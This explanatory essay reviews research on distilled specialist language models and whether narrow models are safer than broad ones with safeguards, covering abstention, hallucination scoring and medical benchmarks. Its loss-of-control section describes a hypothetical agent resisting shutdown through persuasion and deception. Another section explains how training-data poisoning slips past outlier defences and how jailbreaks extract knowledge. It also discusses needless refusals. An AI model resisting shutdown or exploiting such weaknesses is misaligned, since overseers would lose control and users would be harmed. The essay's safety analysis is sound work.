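Kumar and colleagues ran automatic checks on GPT-4o's examples. A classifier rejected any that fell outside the automotive domain, and other checks covered length, format, duplicates and overlap with the test questions. None tested whether the answers were true, so an example that gave the wrong tightening torque for a wheel nut could pass. The Government Digital Service recommends that developers review a random sample of about 10% of the teacher's answers, including for factual accuracy, before generating more.

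The domain check would also remove examples of the teacher declining unrelated questions. Developers who want the student to decline such questions have to exempt these examples from the filter, but including them can make the student decline too often, as Rath (2026) found in *What the Abstention Option Measures*.

Hitachi's results don't show how much the filters contributed, because the team didn't train a student on the unfiltered examples. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) uses a design that could isolate the effect of filtering, since it changes only how the developers select the generated answers and keeps the starting questions and training method the same.

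### Training in stages

DiagnosticSLM was trained in three stages. It first learned to predict the next token in the 206 million tokens of car text, then trained on the mixed set of instructions. The last stage, direct preference optimisation, used pairs of answers to the same question and raised the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. These pairs came from a general dataset, so this stage also included material outside the domain.

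To measure what each stage added, Kumar and colleagues trained several versions of the student and tested them on multiple-choice questions about car repair.

| Version of Llama-3.2-3B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Meta's own instruction-trained version | 36.5% |
| General instructions only | 30.7% |
| Car text, then general instructions | 37.8% |
| Mixed general and car instructions | 38.2% |
| Car text, then mixed instructions | 44.4% |
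| Car text, mixed instructions, then preference training | 45.3% |

The car text added 7.1 percentage points over general instructions alone, the car instructions added 7.5, and the two together added 13.7. The team describes them as working synergistically, but the combined gain is slightly less than the sum of the separate gains, so neither seems to have depended on the other.

The model needed the instruction stage to take the test. After training on car text alone, it answered C to 868 of the 876 questions.

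### Testing inside the domain

The 876 questions came from commercial practice material for the mechanics' exams. Each had four options, so guessing would score about 25%. DiagnosticSLM scored 45.3%, clearly better than the 36.5% for Meta's version of the same model. The improvement of "up to 25%" over other open models in the abstract matches the relative gain over Qwen2.5-3B, a similar-sized model that scored 36.3%, which is an absolute gain of nine percentage points.

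The result is close to a tie with the strongest competitors. Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, scored 43.8%, Gemma-2-9B scored 45.2% and Llama-3.1-8B scored 46.9%. With 876 questions, chance alone could move each score by about three points either way. Retraining can also change the result. *Clarify, Then Focus* (2026), on small models that analyse customer conversations, trained each student three times because one run wasn't enough to tell a real difference from random variation.

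The team made its other three tests from the same set of questions, so they aren't independent evidence. DiagnosticSLM scored 38.3% at answering the questions in its own words, against 36.3% for the next best model of similar size. It also did best at choosing the most likely sentence completion, but Phi-4-mini, another 3.8-billion-parameter model, wrote better summaries on every measure.

The specialist still got more than half the multiple-choice questions wrong. A mechanic would need to know which answers to doubt, but the test measured only the model's accuracy, not its confidence.

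### A smaller build from university regulations

Aslan and Erdoğmus (2026), in *Domain Specific Specialization in Low-Resource Settings*, built an assistant that answers questions about the regulations of Düzce University in Turkey. They tried three datasets. One had 15,000 general examples in Turkish, and another had 2,000 lines of questions and answers about local information, with no source text. The last had 500 examples, each with the regulation that supported the answer, and training on it took two minutes.

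| | Kumar and colleagues | Aslan and Erdoğmus |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
| Domain data | 206 million tokens of text and 20,000 tasks | 500 examples |
| Source of answers | GPT-4o's own knowledge | Regulations, with GPT-5.2 writing the examples |
| Main result | 45.3% of 876 questions | 96.7% of 30 questions |
| Tests outside the domain | None | None |

The scores aren't comparable, because the tests differ in difficulty and size. A score of 29 out of 30 is consistent with a true accuracy between about 83% and 99%. The assistant also correctly answered 27 of 30 direct questions about the regulations, and four of six that required several steps or a numerical comparison.

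Aslan and Erdoğmus report that the larger datasets led to persistent hallucinations (false statements that sound convincing) and conclude that data quality matters more than quantity. But they give no hallucination rate for any version and no accuracy score for the other two. The 500 examples also differed from the rest because they included the source text. The improvement may have come from training the student to read its answer from a document instead of recalling it, and a larger dataset of the same kind might have worked even better.

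The assistant also reportedly rejected 100% of requests that broke the rules. In the example given, a student asks to register by post, and the assistant correctly replies that the regulations don't allow it. The assistant is answering an in-domain question here, not abstaining. The data-preparation instructions required the teacher model to delete any example without supporting text, so the assistant had no training on questions that the regulations don't settle, such as one about another university's deadlines.

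In one of the errors, the assistant contradicted itself on a question within its domain. When asked whether someone with a grade average of 2.00 could take courses from the next semester, it said yes, then added that the average had to be at least 2.25.

### Official guidance and real deployments

A Government Digital Service guide suggests using a student model with one to seven billion parameters and starting with 2,000 to 5,000 questions that resemble real use, including edge cases. It advises developers to test the trained student on new examples, collect more teacher answers where the student does badly, and retrain it, usually two or three times. The guide estimates that the student will typically reach 80% to 95% of the teacher's performance and run five to ten times faster, but it cites no studies for these figures.

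The guide also warns that a student may fail on cases its training data didn't cover, and that training on broad material can produce plausible answers without expert precision. A student distilled on biomedical text may still be able to write code, even though the guide warns that it will probably do badly at software engineering because the relevant knowledge never appeared in its distillation data. The students the guide recommends, such as Mistral 7B, are general models, and like MedGemma they may keep most of their general ability after medical training.

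The guide gives customer support, content filtering, analysis of regulatory documents and clinical advice as examples, but names no organisation that uses a distilled model for any of them. Its claim that a small chatbot could handle 80% of customer inquiries is also hypothetical, because it describes only what "a company could" do.

Some specialist models have been deployed. The models in *LANTERN* rate and explain job matches for users of a live service. *SAGE* (2026) describes a student model that grades search results at production scale after training on 312,000 examples labelled by its teacher. Human grading would cost about 154 times as much. In both systems, other software assembles the student's input in a set format, so these systems provide little evidence about a chatbot that accepts any question.

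Several other specialists haven't reached this stage. Hitachi was still preparing DiagnosticSLM for deployment when it published its results. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026) reports that an eight-billion-parameter scheduling model was more accurate than its teacher, but the test only replayed recorded cases, and one professional scheduler supplied the correct answers. In *Device-Aware Distillation of Small Language Models for Efficient Edge Intelligence*, Sharma, Pau and Cano raised a 1.1-billion-parameter model's accuracy at detecting healthcare fraud from 62% to 95%, close to its teacher's 97%. They ran it on a Raspberry Pi, a small, inexpensive computer, using a public dataset.

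### Testing outside the domain

Aslan and Erdoğmus, Sharma and colleagues, and the Hitachi team report no tests outside the domain, and the UK guide doesn't recommend any. DiagnosticSLM's score would be the same whether it declined the question about battery acid, answered it correctly or gave dangerous advice.

*Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* (2026) tests student models on 14 other tasks as well as the new domain, to see whether they have kept their earlier abilities. Such tests would help show whether a specialist could answer a first-aid question, but not whether it would decline one it couldn't answer.

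Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that a student can match its teacher's score on a task but lose the teacher's ability to recognise when it shouldn't answer. For assistants in high-risk domains, he recommends measuring calibration, abstention, staying within the domain and referral to a person. He also recommends including test cases with ambiguous questions, incomplete information and situations unlike those in training.

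For DiagnosticSLM, this could mean a few hundred questions just outside its domain, on subjects such as forklifts and workshop injuries, and others on unrelated subjects. Developers would record whether the model answered, whether it was right and how confident it was. They would also need ordinary car questions, because a model that declined everything would otherwise appear safe. Giving the same questions to the original Llama-3.2-3B would help show what the domain training had changed.

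Hitachi plans to surround the model with software that enforces the limits of its domain and makes it abstain when its confidence is low. The confidence rule will help with the battery-acid question only if the model is less confident about unfamiliar subjects, which Kumar and colleagues do not report testing.

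## The view that narrow models are safer

Supporters of narrow models argue that a specialist should make fewer confident errors, have fewer dangerous abilities, be easier to inspect and specify, and be less likely to escape human control. A model can have one of these benefits without the others. For example, a car-repair model that declines the question about battery acid may still know how to make a poison, and removing that knowledge would not necessarily stop it from giving bad first-aid advice. In one paragraph on why they study narrow AI, Michaud and colleagues mention all of these benefits except fewer confident errors. The argument about confident errors draws on research from OpenAI, whose best-known models are general.

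### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests of language models reward guessing. A correct answer scores one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. A model with a probability $p$ of being right therefore scores $p$ points on average by answering, which is better than declining whenever $p$ is above zero. OpenAI's post about the research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gives the example of a stranger's birthday. A random date has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, so over thousands of questions a model that guesses will outscore one that admits it doesn't know. Developers who tune their models to do well on these tests therefore encourage guessing.

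Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests of language models and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, a language model grades answers on a ten-point scale, and "I don't know" may still score lower than a passable answer with false statements.

They propose deducting points for mistakes. The test would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold, $t$, and a wrong answer would cost $t/(1-t)$ points. The average score for answering is then:

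$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Declining still scores zero, so answering scores better on average only when this expression is positive. Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p > t$. A mistake loses 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% (misprinted as 2 in the paper), and 9 points at 90%. With the 3-point penalty, answering at 80% confidence gains 0.2 points on average, while answering at 60% confidence loses 0.6.

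OpenAI compares two of its smaller general models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two rows of this table show the results under the two marking schemes.

| Per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 52 | 1 |
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score with a 3-point penalty | −56 | −201 |

Under ordinary marking, o4-mini scores slightly higher, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Neither model is a specialist, so the comparison shows that a general model can often decline to answer but doesn't establish that a narrow one will.

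Tests that measure only accuracy reward specialists for guessing, too. Hitachi's multiple-choice test was scored this way, and DiagnosticSLM got fewer than half the questions right. If it answered every question, even a 1-point penalty for each wrong answer would give it a negative total, which is worse than the zero it would get by replying "I don't know" every time.

A specialist's developers do have one advantage in setting the penalty. Kalai and colleagues say the penalty should ideally reflect the harm a mistake would do, but they consider this impractical for general tests because the harm depends on the application and the users. A hospital has far fewer applications to consider. If it decides that wrongly clearing a dangerous drug combination does nine times as much harm as a correct answer does good, it can test its assistant with a threshold of 90%. It could also state the same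 threshold in its instructions to a general model, as Kalai and colleagues propose for tests.

The evidence for this account of guessing is mostly mathematical. Vempala, who co-wrote the research, calls it "entirely theoretical" in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The SimpleQA figures fit the theory, but they don't show that a change in marking caused the difference between the two models.

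### Facts without a pattern

Better marking wouldn't remove every cause of false answers. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. Kalai and colleagues show that if a base model fits its training text well, its error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in that text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A specialist's domain also contains isolated facts, such as the right torque for a wheel nut on a rare car.

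Kalai and colleagues point out that it's easy to build a system that never makes up an answer. Their example combines a calculator with a database of questions and answers, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. This system is reliable because it is so narrow. A question is either in the database or not, so the software never has to estimate its confidence in an answer.

A distilled specialist has no fixed list of questions, because developers want it to answer ones that nobody wrote down in advance. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

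### The Māori example

In its post, OpenAI gives the most direct argument that a small model might make fewer confident errors. Replying to the claim that only larger models can avoid hallucinations, OpenAI says that it can be easier for a small model to know its limits. Asked a question in Māori, a small model that has learned no Māori "can simply say 'I don't know'", while a model that has learned some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

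OpenAI doesn't report testing this hypothetical comparison. The comparison does illustrate a real advantage of complete ignorance, because a model with no relevant knowledge only has to detect that it has none. But a specialist has this advantage only under certain conditions.

The model has to detect that the question is unfamiliar. This should be fairly easy with Māori, which looks different from English throughout. It is probably harder with a question about rinsing battery acid out of an eye, which is in ordinary English and uses mostly words that could appear in a car manual. Kalai and colleagues list prompts unlike the training data as a separate cause of errors. Their example is whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead, which some models may get wrong even though every word is familiar.

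Developers also have to train the model to decline questions, because otherwise it can answer fluently on subjects its training didn't cover. Hitachi left the teacher model's refusals out of DiagnosticSLM's training data.

Most specialists know something outside their domain. DiagnosticSLM had general pretraining, so it is more like the model that knows some Māori than the one that knows none. A medical assistant that gets a difficult oncology question also has only partial knowledge.

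OpenAI adds that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate. The mathematical paper supports this only in a limited sense. Its measure of calibration is so weak that a model giving every plausible response the same probability would count as calibrated. Such a model would need no knowledge and hardly any computation, but most of what it wrote would be false. It would take experiments to find out whether real distilled models can estimate their own reliability well enough to be useful.

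### Fewer dangerous abilities

A general model used only as a coding assistant also contains knowledge of Roman history, cooking and medicine. Most of this knowledge is just wasteful, but some of it could be dangerous. Michaud and colleagues suggest that narrow systems may have fewer abilities that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

This is what Buhl and colleagues, writing about safety cases, call an inability argument. Its appeal is that it doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. A general model trained to refuse questions about nerve agents still contains the information, and a user may extract it with a cleverly worded prompt (a jailbreak), but no prompt can extract information the model never learned. The protection would also remain after the model's weights were released, when the original operator's filters no longer apply, although someone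 could still train the model further.

The argument applies only to models with narrow abilities, so it doesn't cover MedGemma or any other specialist that keeps most of its general abilities. Developers may also find it hard to leave general abilities out. In one of Michaud and colleagues' experiments, networks learned a narrow task only when they also trained on simpler, related tasks.

A narrow model's safety also depends on its domain. If DiagnosticSLM really contained only knowledge about cars, it would be little help to someone making a biological weapon. A model specialized in virology might be more help than a general model of the same size, because its developers would have chosen training material on that subject. Medicine falls between the two. A model that assists pharmacists has to identify dangerous drug combinations, and a poisoner would want the same information. Removing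 that information would make the model useless for its main job.

### What counts as a specialised system

El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) make the fullest argument for specialisation in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*. They criticise the EU's AI Act for restricting some specialised models more than general ones, and compare this to giving a family doctor more freedom than an ophthalmologist to operate on an eye.

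They also explain why "specialised" is hard to define. If a social media company uses a language model to translate posts, the use could be described as social media, translation or predicting the next token, and the model looks more or less general depending on the description. They count the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform, though they admit this definition isn't fully rigorous. Under it, a system is specialised if it offers only a few well-specified services, whatever happens inside it, so a recommendation system with trillions of parameters can qualify.

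By this definition, a large general model would also count as narrow if a hospital offered it only for checking drug interactions, even though only its permitted use would be narrow. The definition suits an engineer who wants to know what a component will be asked to do, but it doesn't support the claim that specialised systems have fewer dangerous abilities.

### Model size and mixed data

El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that larger models are harder to secure. One reason is poisoning, in which an attacker plants malicious examples in the training data. The main defences rely on detecting outliers, which are harder to recognise when a model has many parameters.

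Suppose each training example yields a proposed change to every parameter, and the changes from clean examples differ from their average by about one unit per parameter, in random directions. The overall distance grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so with 10,000 parameters, a clean example's change is about 100 units from the average. An attacker's example can push every parameter one unit from the average in a chosen direction and be no further away than a clean one. Across many examples, the clean differences mostly cancel out, while the attacker's add up.

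Privacy is harder to protect in larger models. Differential privacy, the leading method of hiding individual records in the training data, adds a little noise to every parameter, so larger models need more noise. Jailbreaking depends more on how much text a model accepts at once than on its size, because a longer prompt gives an attacker more room to change the model's behaviour.

These are reasons to prefer small models with short inputs, whether or not they are specialists. A general model with three billion parameters has the same advantages as DiagnosticSLM, and a specialised system with trillions of parameters has none of them. Three billion parameters is still large for the poisoning argument.

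The argument about data is more closely connected to narrowness. General models need varied text, which developers usually collect from the web, and private or malicious material is harder to find in a varied collection. A developer who wants only pages about cars can filter out the rest, as Hitachi's team did. But an attacker could plant false advice on a page about brakes that would pass the subject-matter checks. The team also had no control over the text Meta used to pretrain the student model.

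El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that varied data has a statistical benefit. According to Stein's paradox, someone estimating three or more quantities can reduce the expected total error by combining the data, even if the quantities are unrelated. El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that this result doesn't account for the computation required and assumes that all the data is safe to learn from. Their reply answers the security question, but a general model may still be more accurate, which also matters for safety in a hospital.

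### Modules and least privilege

Software engineers usually divide a complex system into modules, each with a defined job, so that they can test and replace each one separately, and sometimes prove it correct. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of SHA-256, a function that converts any file into a short fingerprint. It does only this, so researchers have been able to study it thoroughly, and much modern software now relies on it.

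When a module has a defined job, developers can also apply the principle of least privilege, giving it only the access it needs. A drug-interaction checker needs a list of prescriptions and a way to return a warning, but not the internet, the hospital's email or permission to change a prescription. An attacker who takes control of it can make it give false warnings or miss real dangers, but can't use it to send patient records elsewhere.

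This doesn't make the module harmless, because other software or people may act on its output. El-Mhamdi and colleagues mention research in which a language model that automatically replied to emails could spread a self-copying spam message. In the hospital, a missed warning could still kill someone if the pharmacist relied completely on the checker.

An operator can restrict a general model in the same way, by running it without internet access and accepting only certain inputs. But people want general assistants to do many things, including tasks nobody has thought of yet, so operators have reason to give them wide access. It's easier to say in advance what access a specialist won't need.

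### The limits of specification

El-Mhamdi and colleagues value specialisation mainly because it allows specification, a precise statement of what a module does well and what it can't do safely. Some programming languages can check before release that a module of ordinary software meets parts of its specification. Learned models are hard to check this way, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest this may be why developers call the models' bugs "hallucinations".

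Narrowing the subject doesn't necessarily make a task easy to specify. El-Mhamdi and colleagues list translation and email drafting among the tasks that are extremely hard to specify, though both sound narrow. Some tasks would need enormously long specifications, and people disagree about what other tasks should achieve. A hospital could specify that its drug-interaction checker must return "safe", "dangerous" or "unknown" for any pair of drugs on a list, but it would struggle to specify a good reply to a frightened patient who describes chest pain in their own words. For tasks like this, El-Mhamdi and colleagues recommend specifying who may change the rules and how, as a constitution does for laws.

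They also warn against specialising too far, which they call hypertelia, a term from biology for the growth of an organ beyond its usefulness, such as antlers too heavy for the deer. The philosopher Gilbert Simondon applied it to tools so closely adapted to one setting that they stop working well in any other. A car-repair model that had lost all knowledge of first aid would fit the description if it also failed to tell the mechanic to get help. The risk increases when software, rather than an experienced professional, divides the work among many small models.

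### System safety and the case for simpler models

System safety is a branch of engineering that deals with hazards in whole systems, including the people and procedures around a machine. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) uses this approach to argue against general-purpose AI in settings where mistakes can cause serious harm.

Dobbe's argument relies on what system-safety engineers call the curse of flexibility. The strength of steel limits what a bridge designer can build, but software has no such physical limit, so developers keep adding functions, and then patches when something goes wrong, until they reach the limit of what people can understand. Dobbe considers generative AI an extreme case, since even its developers can't explain much of what happens inside a large model. When other companies build products on that model, its developers are also further removed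 from the doctors or mechanics who understand the work.

Dobbe concludes that many safety-critical applications should use less complex models, or something other than AI, so that engineers can design the whole system around clear safety requirements. This goes further than recommending distillation. A three-billion-parameter student is less complex than its teacher, but nobody can tell what it will do by reading its weights. The database with a calculator attached is closer to what Dobbe recommends, and a hospital might be better off using one to check known drug interactions.

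Dobbe also insists that no model is safe in isolation. Wrong weather forecasts seldom cause air accidents, because pilots get updated measurements and train for sudden changes. Even a highly accurate face-recognition system can do great harm if its operator uses it to persecute people. By this reasoning, a narrow model is safer only if its narrowness helps the people around it prevent or catch mistakes.

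### Less room for loss of control

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of a very capable AI agent, a system that plans and acts to achieve goals with little supervision. The agent's developers might specify its goal badly, or it might learn a goal that fits the intended behaviour in training but not in use. In either case, the agent could have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve its goal if it isn't running. Persuasion, deception and programming skills would help it to resist.

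An agent with only narrow skills would have fewer ways to do this. Bengio and colleagues list narrow knowledge as one of several ways to reduce the risks, along with limiting what an agent can do and how far ahead it can plan, and having another AI check its actions. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent learned to shorten waiting lists by cancelling difficult patients' appointments. That would be a serious failure, but if the agent knew nothing about computer security or how to influence staff, the hospital could turn it off.

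Michaud and colleagues make a broader version of the argument, which they describe as more imaginative than their others. Acting independently in the world takes many different skills, so people might keep more control over the long term if they relied on a collection of narrow tools instead of general agents. This assumes that connecting the tools wouldn't restore the missing breadth.

Neither paper establishes how narrow an agent must be to be safe, and some useful specialists need the same skills that cause concern. A coding specialist must be able to program, and a customer complaints specialist must be good at persuading people. For these agents, limits on actions and planning may matter more than limits on knowledge, and developers can also limit a general model's actions and planning.

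Bengio and colleagues favour removing agency over narrowing a model's knowledge. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own, and that could help with research across many fields. Their proposal implies that the main danger is the combination of wide ability and independent action, and that removing either one would help.

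### Specialising for performance

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) also favor specialized models in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, but they argue that specialists perform better, not that they are safer. A model has limited capacity, and training it on conflicting tasks can make it worse at each of them, a problem called negative transfer. Their main example is AlphaFold, which dramatically improved protein structure prediction because its developers designed it for that task. They don't expect the best system for predicting protein structures to also be the best at folding laundry.

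Better performance would improve safety by reducing mistakes, but the model would state its remaining mistakes no less confidently. If specializing makes a model better at its subject, a specialist in a harmful field such as toxins should also be better at it, which could make that model more dangerous.

The performance claim is uncertain for language models. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks helps when the tasks share an underlying structure, as many language tasks do. Michaud and colleagues observe that the most capable systems in any field are currently general. OpenAI's o3, for example, did much better than MedGemma on the harder medical test.

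The system that Goldfeder and colleagues want wouldn't be narrow in the sense that matters for safety. They define superhuman adaptable intelligence as the capacity to learn to outperform people at anything people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. It would be hard to make an inability argument for such a system, because it could quickly learn any dangerous ability it lacked.

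## The view that broad models with safeguards are safer

A hospital that wants an assistant for drug doses could use a large general model instead of building a small specialist. It would give the model its prescribing guidelines, block questions on other subjects and have staff review a sample of the answers. Supporters of this approach accept that the model still holds dangerous knowledge and rely on the safeguards to contain it. In return, they expect a model that is better at detecting unfamiliar problems, makes fewer mistakes within the domain and is easier to maintain than a collection of specialists.

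### Recognising an unfamiliar problem

Suppose a father asks a specialist drug-dosing model how much paracetamol to give his 20 kg daughter, who has a headache and nausea. He adds that he and his wife have had the same headaches since they turned the heating on, and that they all feel better outdoors. A model that knows only about doses can correctly calculate 300 mg, at 15 mg per kilogram. But the details suggest carbon monoxide poisoning from a faulty boiler, and the family needs to leave the house and get medical help.

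The specialist has no obvious reason to hesitate, because the drug, the weight and the symptoms are all familiar. A filter that checks the subject would let the question through, since it is about a dose. The warning sign is the combination of several ill people, a heater and fresh air, which a model that was never trained on carbon monoxide wouldn't recognize. In OpenAI's Māori example, a model with no knowledge of the language could tell that the whole question was unfamiliar, whereas the specialist here understands the question and lacks only knowledge of the danger.

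A model needs broad knowledge to notice the poisoning, but that knowledge may not be enough. A general model was almost certainly trained on text about carbon monoxide, yet it could still give the dose without raising the possibility of poisoning. The gap in a dosing specialist's knowledge is also fairly small. Developers could train the specialist on common emergencies, or program the software to ask whether anyone else in the house is ill. Those fixes work for dangers developers think of in advance, so the argument for breadth is strongest for unforeseen dangers.

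Tests of medical models offer some indirect support. In *Beyond Classification Accuracy* (2025), MedGemma-27B did well at naming the single most likely diagnosis, but Google's large general model Gemini 2.5 Pro was still better at producing a range of possible diagnoses. The dosing assistant would need the second skill to identify poisoning as a possibility. In *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025), which covers models that interpret images as well as text, the specialists often did better on the kinds of medical image they had trained on but did poorly on rare kinds. Neither result shows that a general model would recognise a question outside its field, and Gemini's advantage could come from its size or reasoning ability rather than its breadth.

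### Model size and abstention

A model also has to recognise when it can't answer. According to *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that a model given the right prompt could estimate the probability that its answer was correct, and that these estimates were better calibrated in larger models. This suggests that larger models can better judge their own reliability, but not that they will decline questions they are likely to get wrong.

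Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether 20 models would decline to answer more than 35,000 questions that had no definite answer, often because information was missing. One question was how much of a drug to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram, with no weight given for the dog. The researchers counted how often each model abstained, for example by saying that it didn't know or by pointing out the missing information. Among versions of Meta's Llama with eight, 70 and 405 billion parameters, size made almost no difference to the average abstention rate. On one set of medical questions, the rate fell close to zero. Small differences between models mean little, because another language model judged which responses counted as abstentions, and its judgments matched human labels on only 88% of a sample.

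The type of training had a clearer effect. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without it. One of the two was a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek's R1. These models often invented the missing information and gave a firm answer even when their written reasoning contained doubts.

Some studies find an advantage for larger models. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that larger reasoning models tended to be better at abstaining. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), which tests models on questions about a robot's surroundings, larger models abstained more reliably than smaller ones from the same family, but this pattern did not hold across families. Larger models may also be less likely to abstain when they should answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine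 Uncertainty* (2025) found that models often answered "Unknown" to questions that were definitely true or false, and that larger models could do this less. Needless refusals also affect safety, because a pharmacist who gets too many may stop consulting the assistant.

Targeted training can make up for a small size. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a three-billion-parameter model trained to decline unanswerable questions and explain what was wrong with them. It matched or beat much larger models without this training. Large models also remain overconfident without it. Zhang and colleagues compared the confidence and accuracy of leading general models on science questions and found that confidence far exceeded accuracy in almost all of them.

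Developers who want a model to abstain should therefore pay more attention to how they train it than to its size. But these experiments mostly use questions with a flaw that is visible in the text, such as a missing weight, and a small model can learn to look for such flaws. They also compare models by number of parameters, not by the range of subjects they were trained on. A direct test of the argument for breadth would be to train two models of the same size, one on medicine alone and one on many subjects, and give both the father's question.

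### Medical models and their general originals

A specialist might still be safer if it made fewer mistakes within its own field. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that clinical models with only 345 million parameters did substantially better on hospital text than much larger general models prompted with instructions and examples. But *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024) reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 outperformed every medical model it was compared with. Medical models still beat general Llama 2 models of the same size at clinical reasoning.

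Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, questioned even that advantage. They compared ten medical language models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, against the general models they were built from, so each pair differed only in the additional medical training. They suspected that earlier comparisons had used prompts that suited the medical model, so they chose the best prompt for each model separately from up to 110 combinations of format and examples. They counted a difference only if it was unlikely to be due to chance.

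| Test | Medical model better | No clear difference | Medical model worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, no examples in the prompt | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge, three examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes, no examples | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes, three examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |

Some of these losses came from the form of the answers. When the software forced models to choose an answer letter, the medical models did worse on only 14.6% of the knowledge tests given without examples and better on 16.9%. The medical training seems to have left most of the models' knowledge intact but made some of them less able to give a usable answer. That is still a problem in a hospital, but it's easier to fix than lost knowledge.

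The last row of the table covers only 30 comparisons, and individual models varied widely. With no examples in the prompt, Clinical-Camel-70B beat its original on seven of the eight clinical-note tests, perhaps partly because the original had not been trained to follow instructions. The medical version won none of its three tests when the prompt included three examples. Jeong and colleagues also fine-tuned both models in each pair on practice questions from each test. The medical versions then gained an average of 1.6% on knowledge questions and showed no clear gain on clinical notes.

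Jeong and colleagues suggest that general models may already have strong medical knowledge because their pretraining text may include the same articles that developers later used to train the medical models. Their finding may not extend to subjects that general text covers thinly, such as car repair, where Hitachi's model outperformed the general model it was built from. Most of the ten medical models learned from biomedical text and exam questions rather than from a stronger teacher, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about distillation.

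### Specialists against current general models

Two recent studies of OpenEvidence, a tool that answers doctors' clinical questions, reached opposite conclusions. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found that leading general models did better than specialised clinical tools. *Nature Medicine* published a later version in June 2026. According to a news article in JMIR, a medical informatics journal, the general models beat tools from OpenEvidence and UpToDate on three measures. In the article, the MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi says that general models large enough to incorporate specialist data often outperform smaller, purpose-built ones. But in *Nature Medicine*'s *Peer Review File*, a reviewer of the first version wrote that "fundamental flaws" in the design undermined the study's conclusions.

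The specialist won in the other study. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence with three leading general models of the time, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, on 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence. 149 doctors saw pairs of answers in their own specialty, without knowing which system had written them, and chose the better one. They judged OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons and less accurate in 14.7%. Averaged over its three rivals, OpenEvidence's win rate on accuracy was 24.7 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Claude and Gemini each won about as often as they lost.

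OpenEvidence ran the survey, paid the doctors, and took the questions from its own users. It emailed 12,000 doctors, and only 1.2% completed the evaluation. These are serious reasons for caution, although outside researchers planned the analysis and did it without knowing which system was which. The advantage was 22.6 points among doctors without an OpenEvidence account. It fell to 14.1 points on questions from HealthBench, an independent medical test.

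Feng and colleagues point out that the earlier study drew its questions from a hospital's ChatGPT system and used 12 graders from one institution. Doctors may ask the two systems different things, so each system may have had an advantage on questions from its own users.

OpenEvidence is also a complete system, so its win doesn't show that the model inside it is small or narrow. Feng and colleagues attribute the result to engineering and customisation for a particular group of users. They gave the general models web search but only limited clinical instructions. A hospital could customise a general model in the same way, which is what supporters of broad models recommend.

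How the models themselves compare depends heavily on the task. In *PsychiatryBench*, MedGemma averaged 78.5%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 80.2%. MedGemma beat nearly all the general models at identifying specific disorders, but it scored 81.7% on management plans and 87.7% on sequences of linked questions, while leading general models scored about 96% on this kind of open-ended work. On medical images, MedGemma outperformed much larger general models, according to *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*. Its four-billion-parameter version cost 500 times less to run than the most expensive rival.

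MedGemma had less of an advantage in other tests. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) asked models to assess biomedical research articles, and MedGemma scored about the same as the general Gemma 3. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that MedGemma-27B often ranked second, but the other medical models did no better than several general ones. The researchers caution that the models also differed in age, design and scale, so the result doesn't show that medical training is ineffective.

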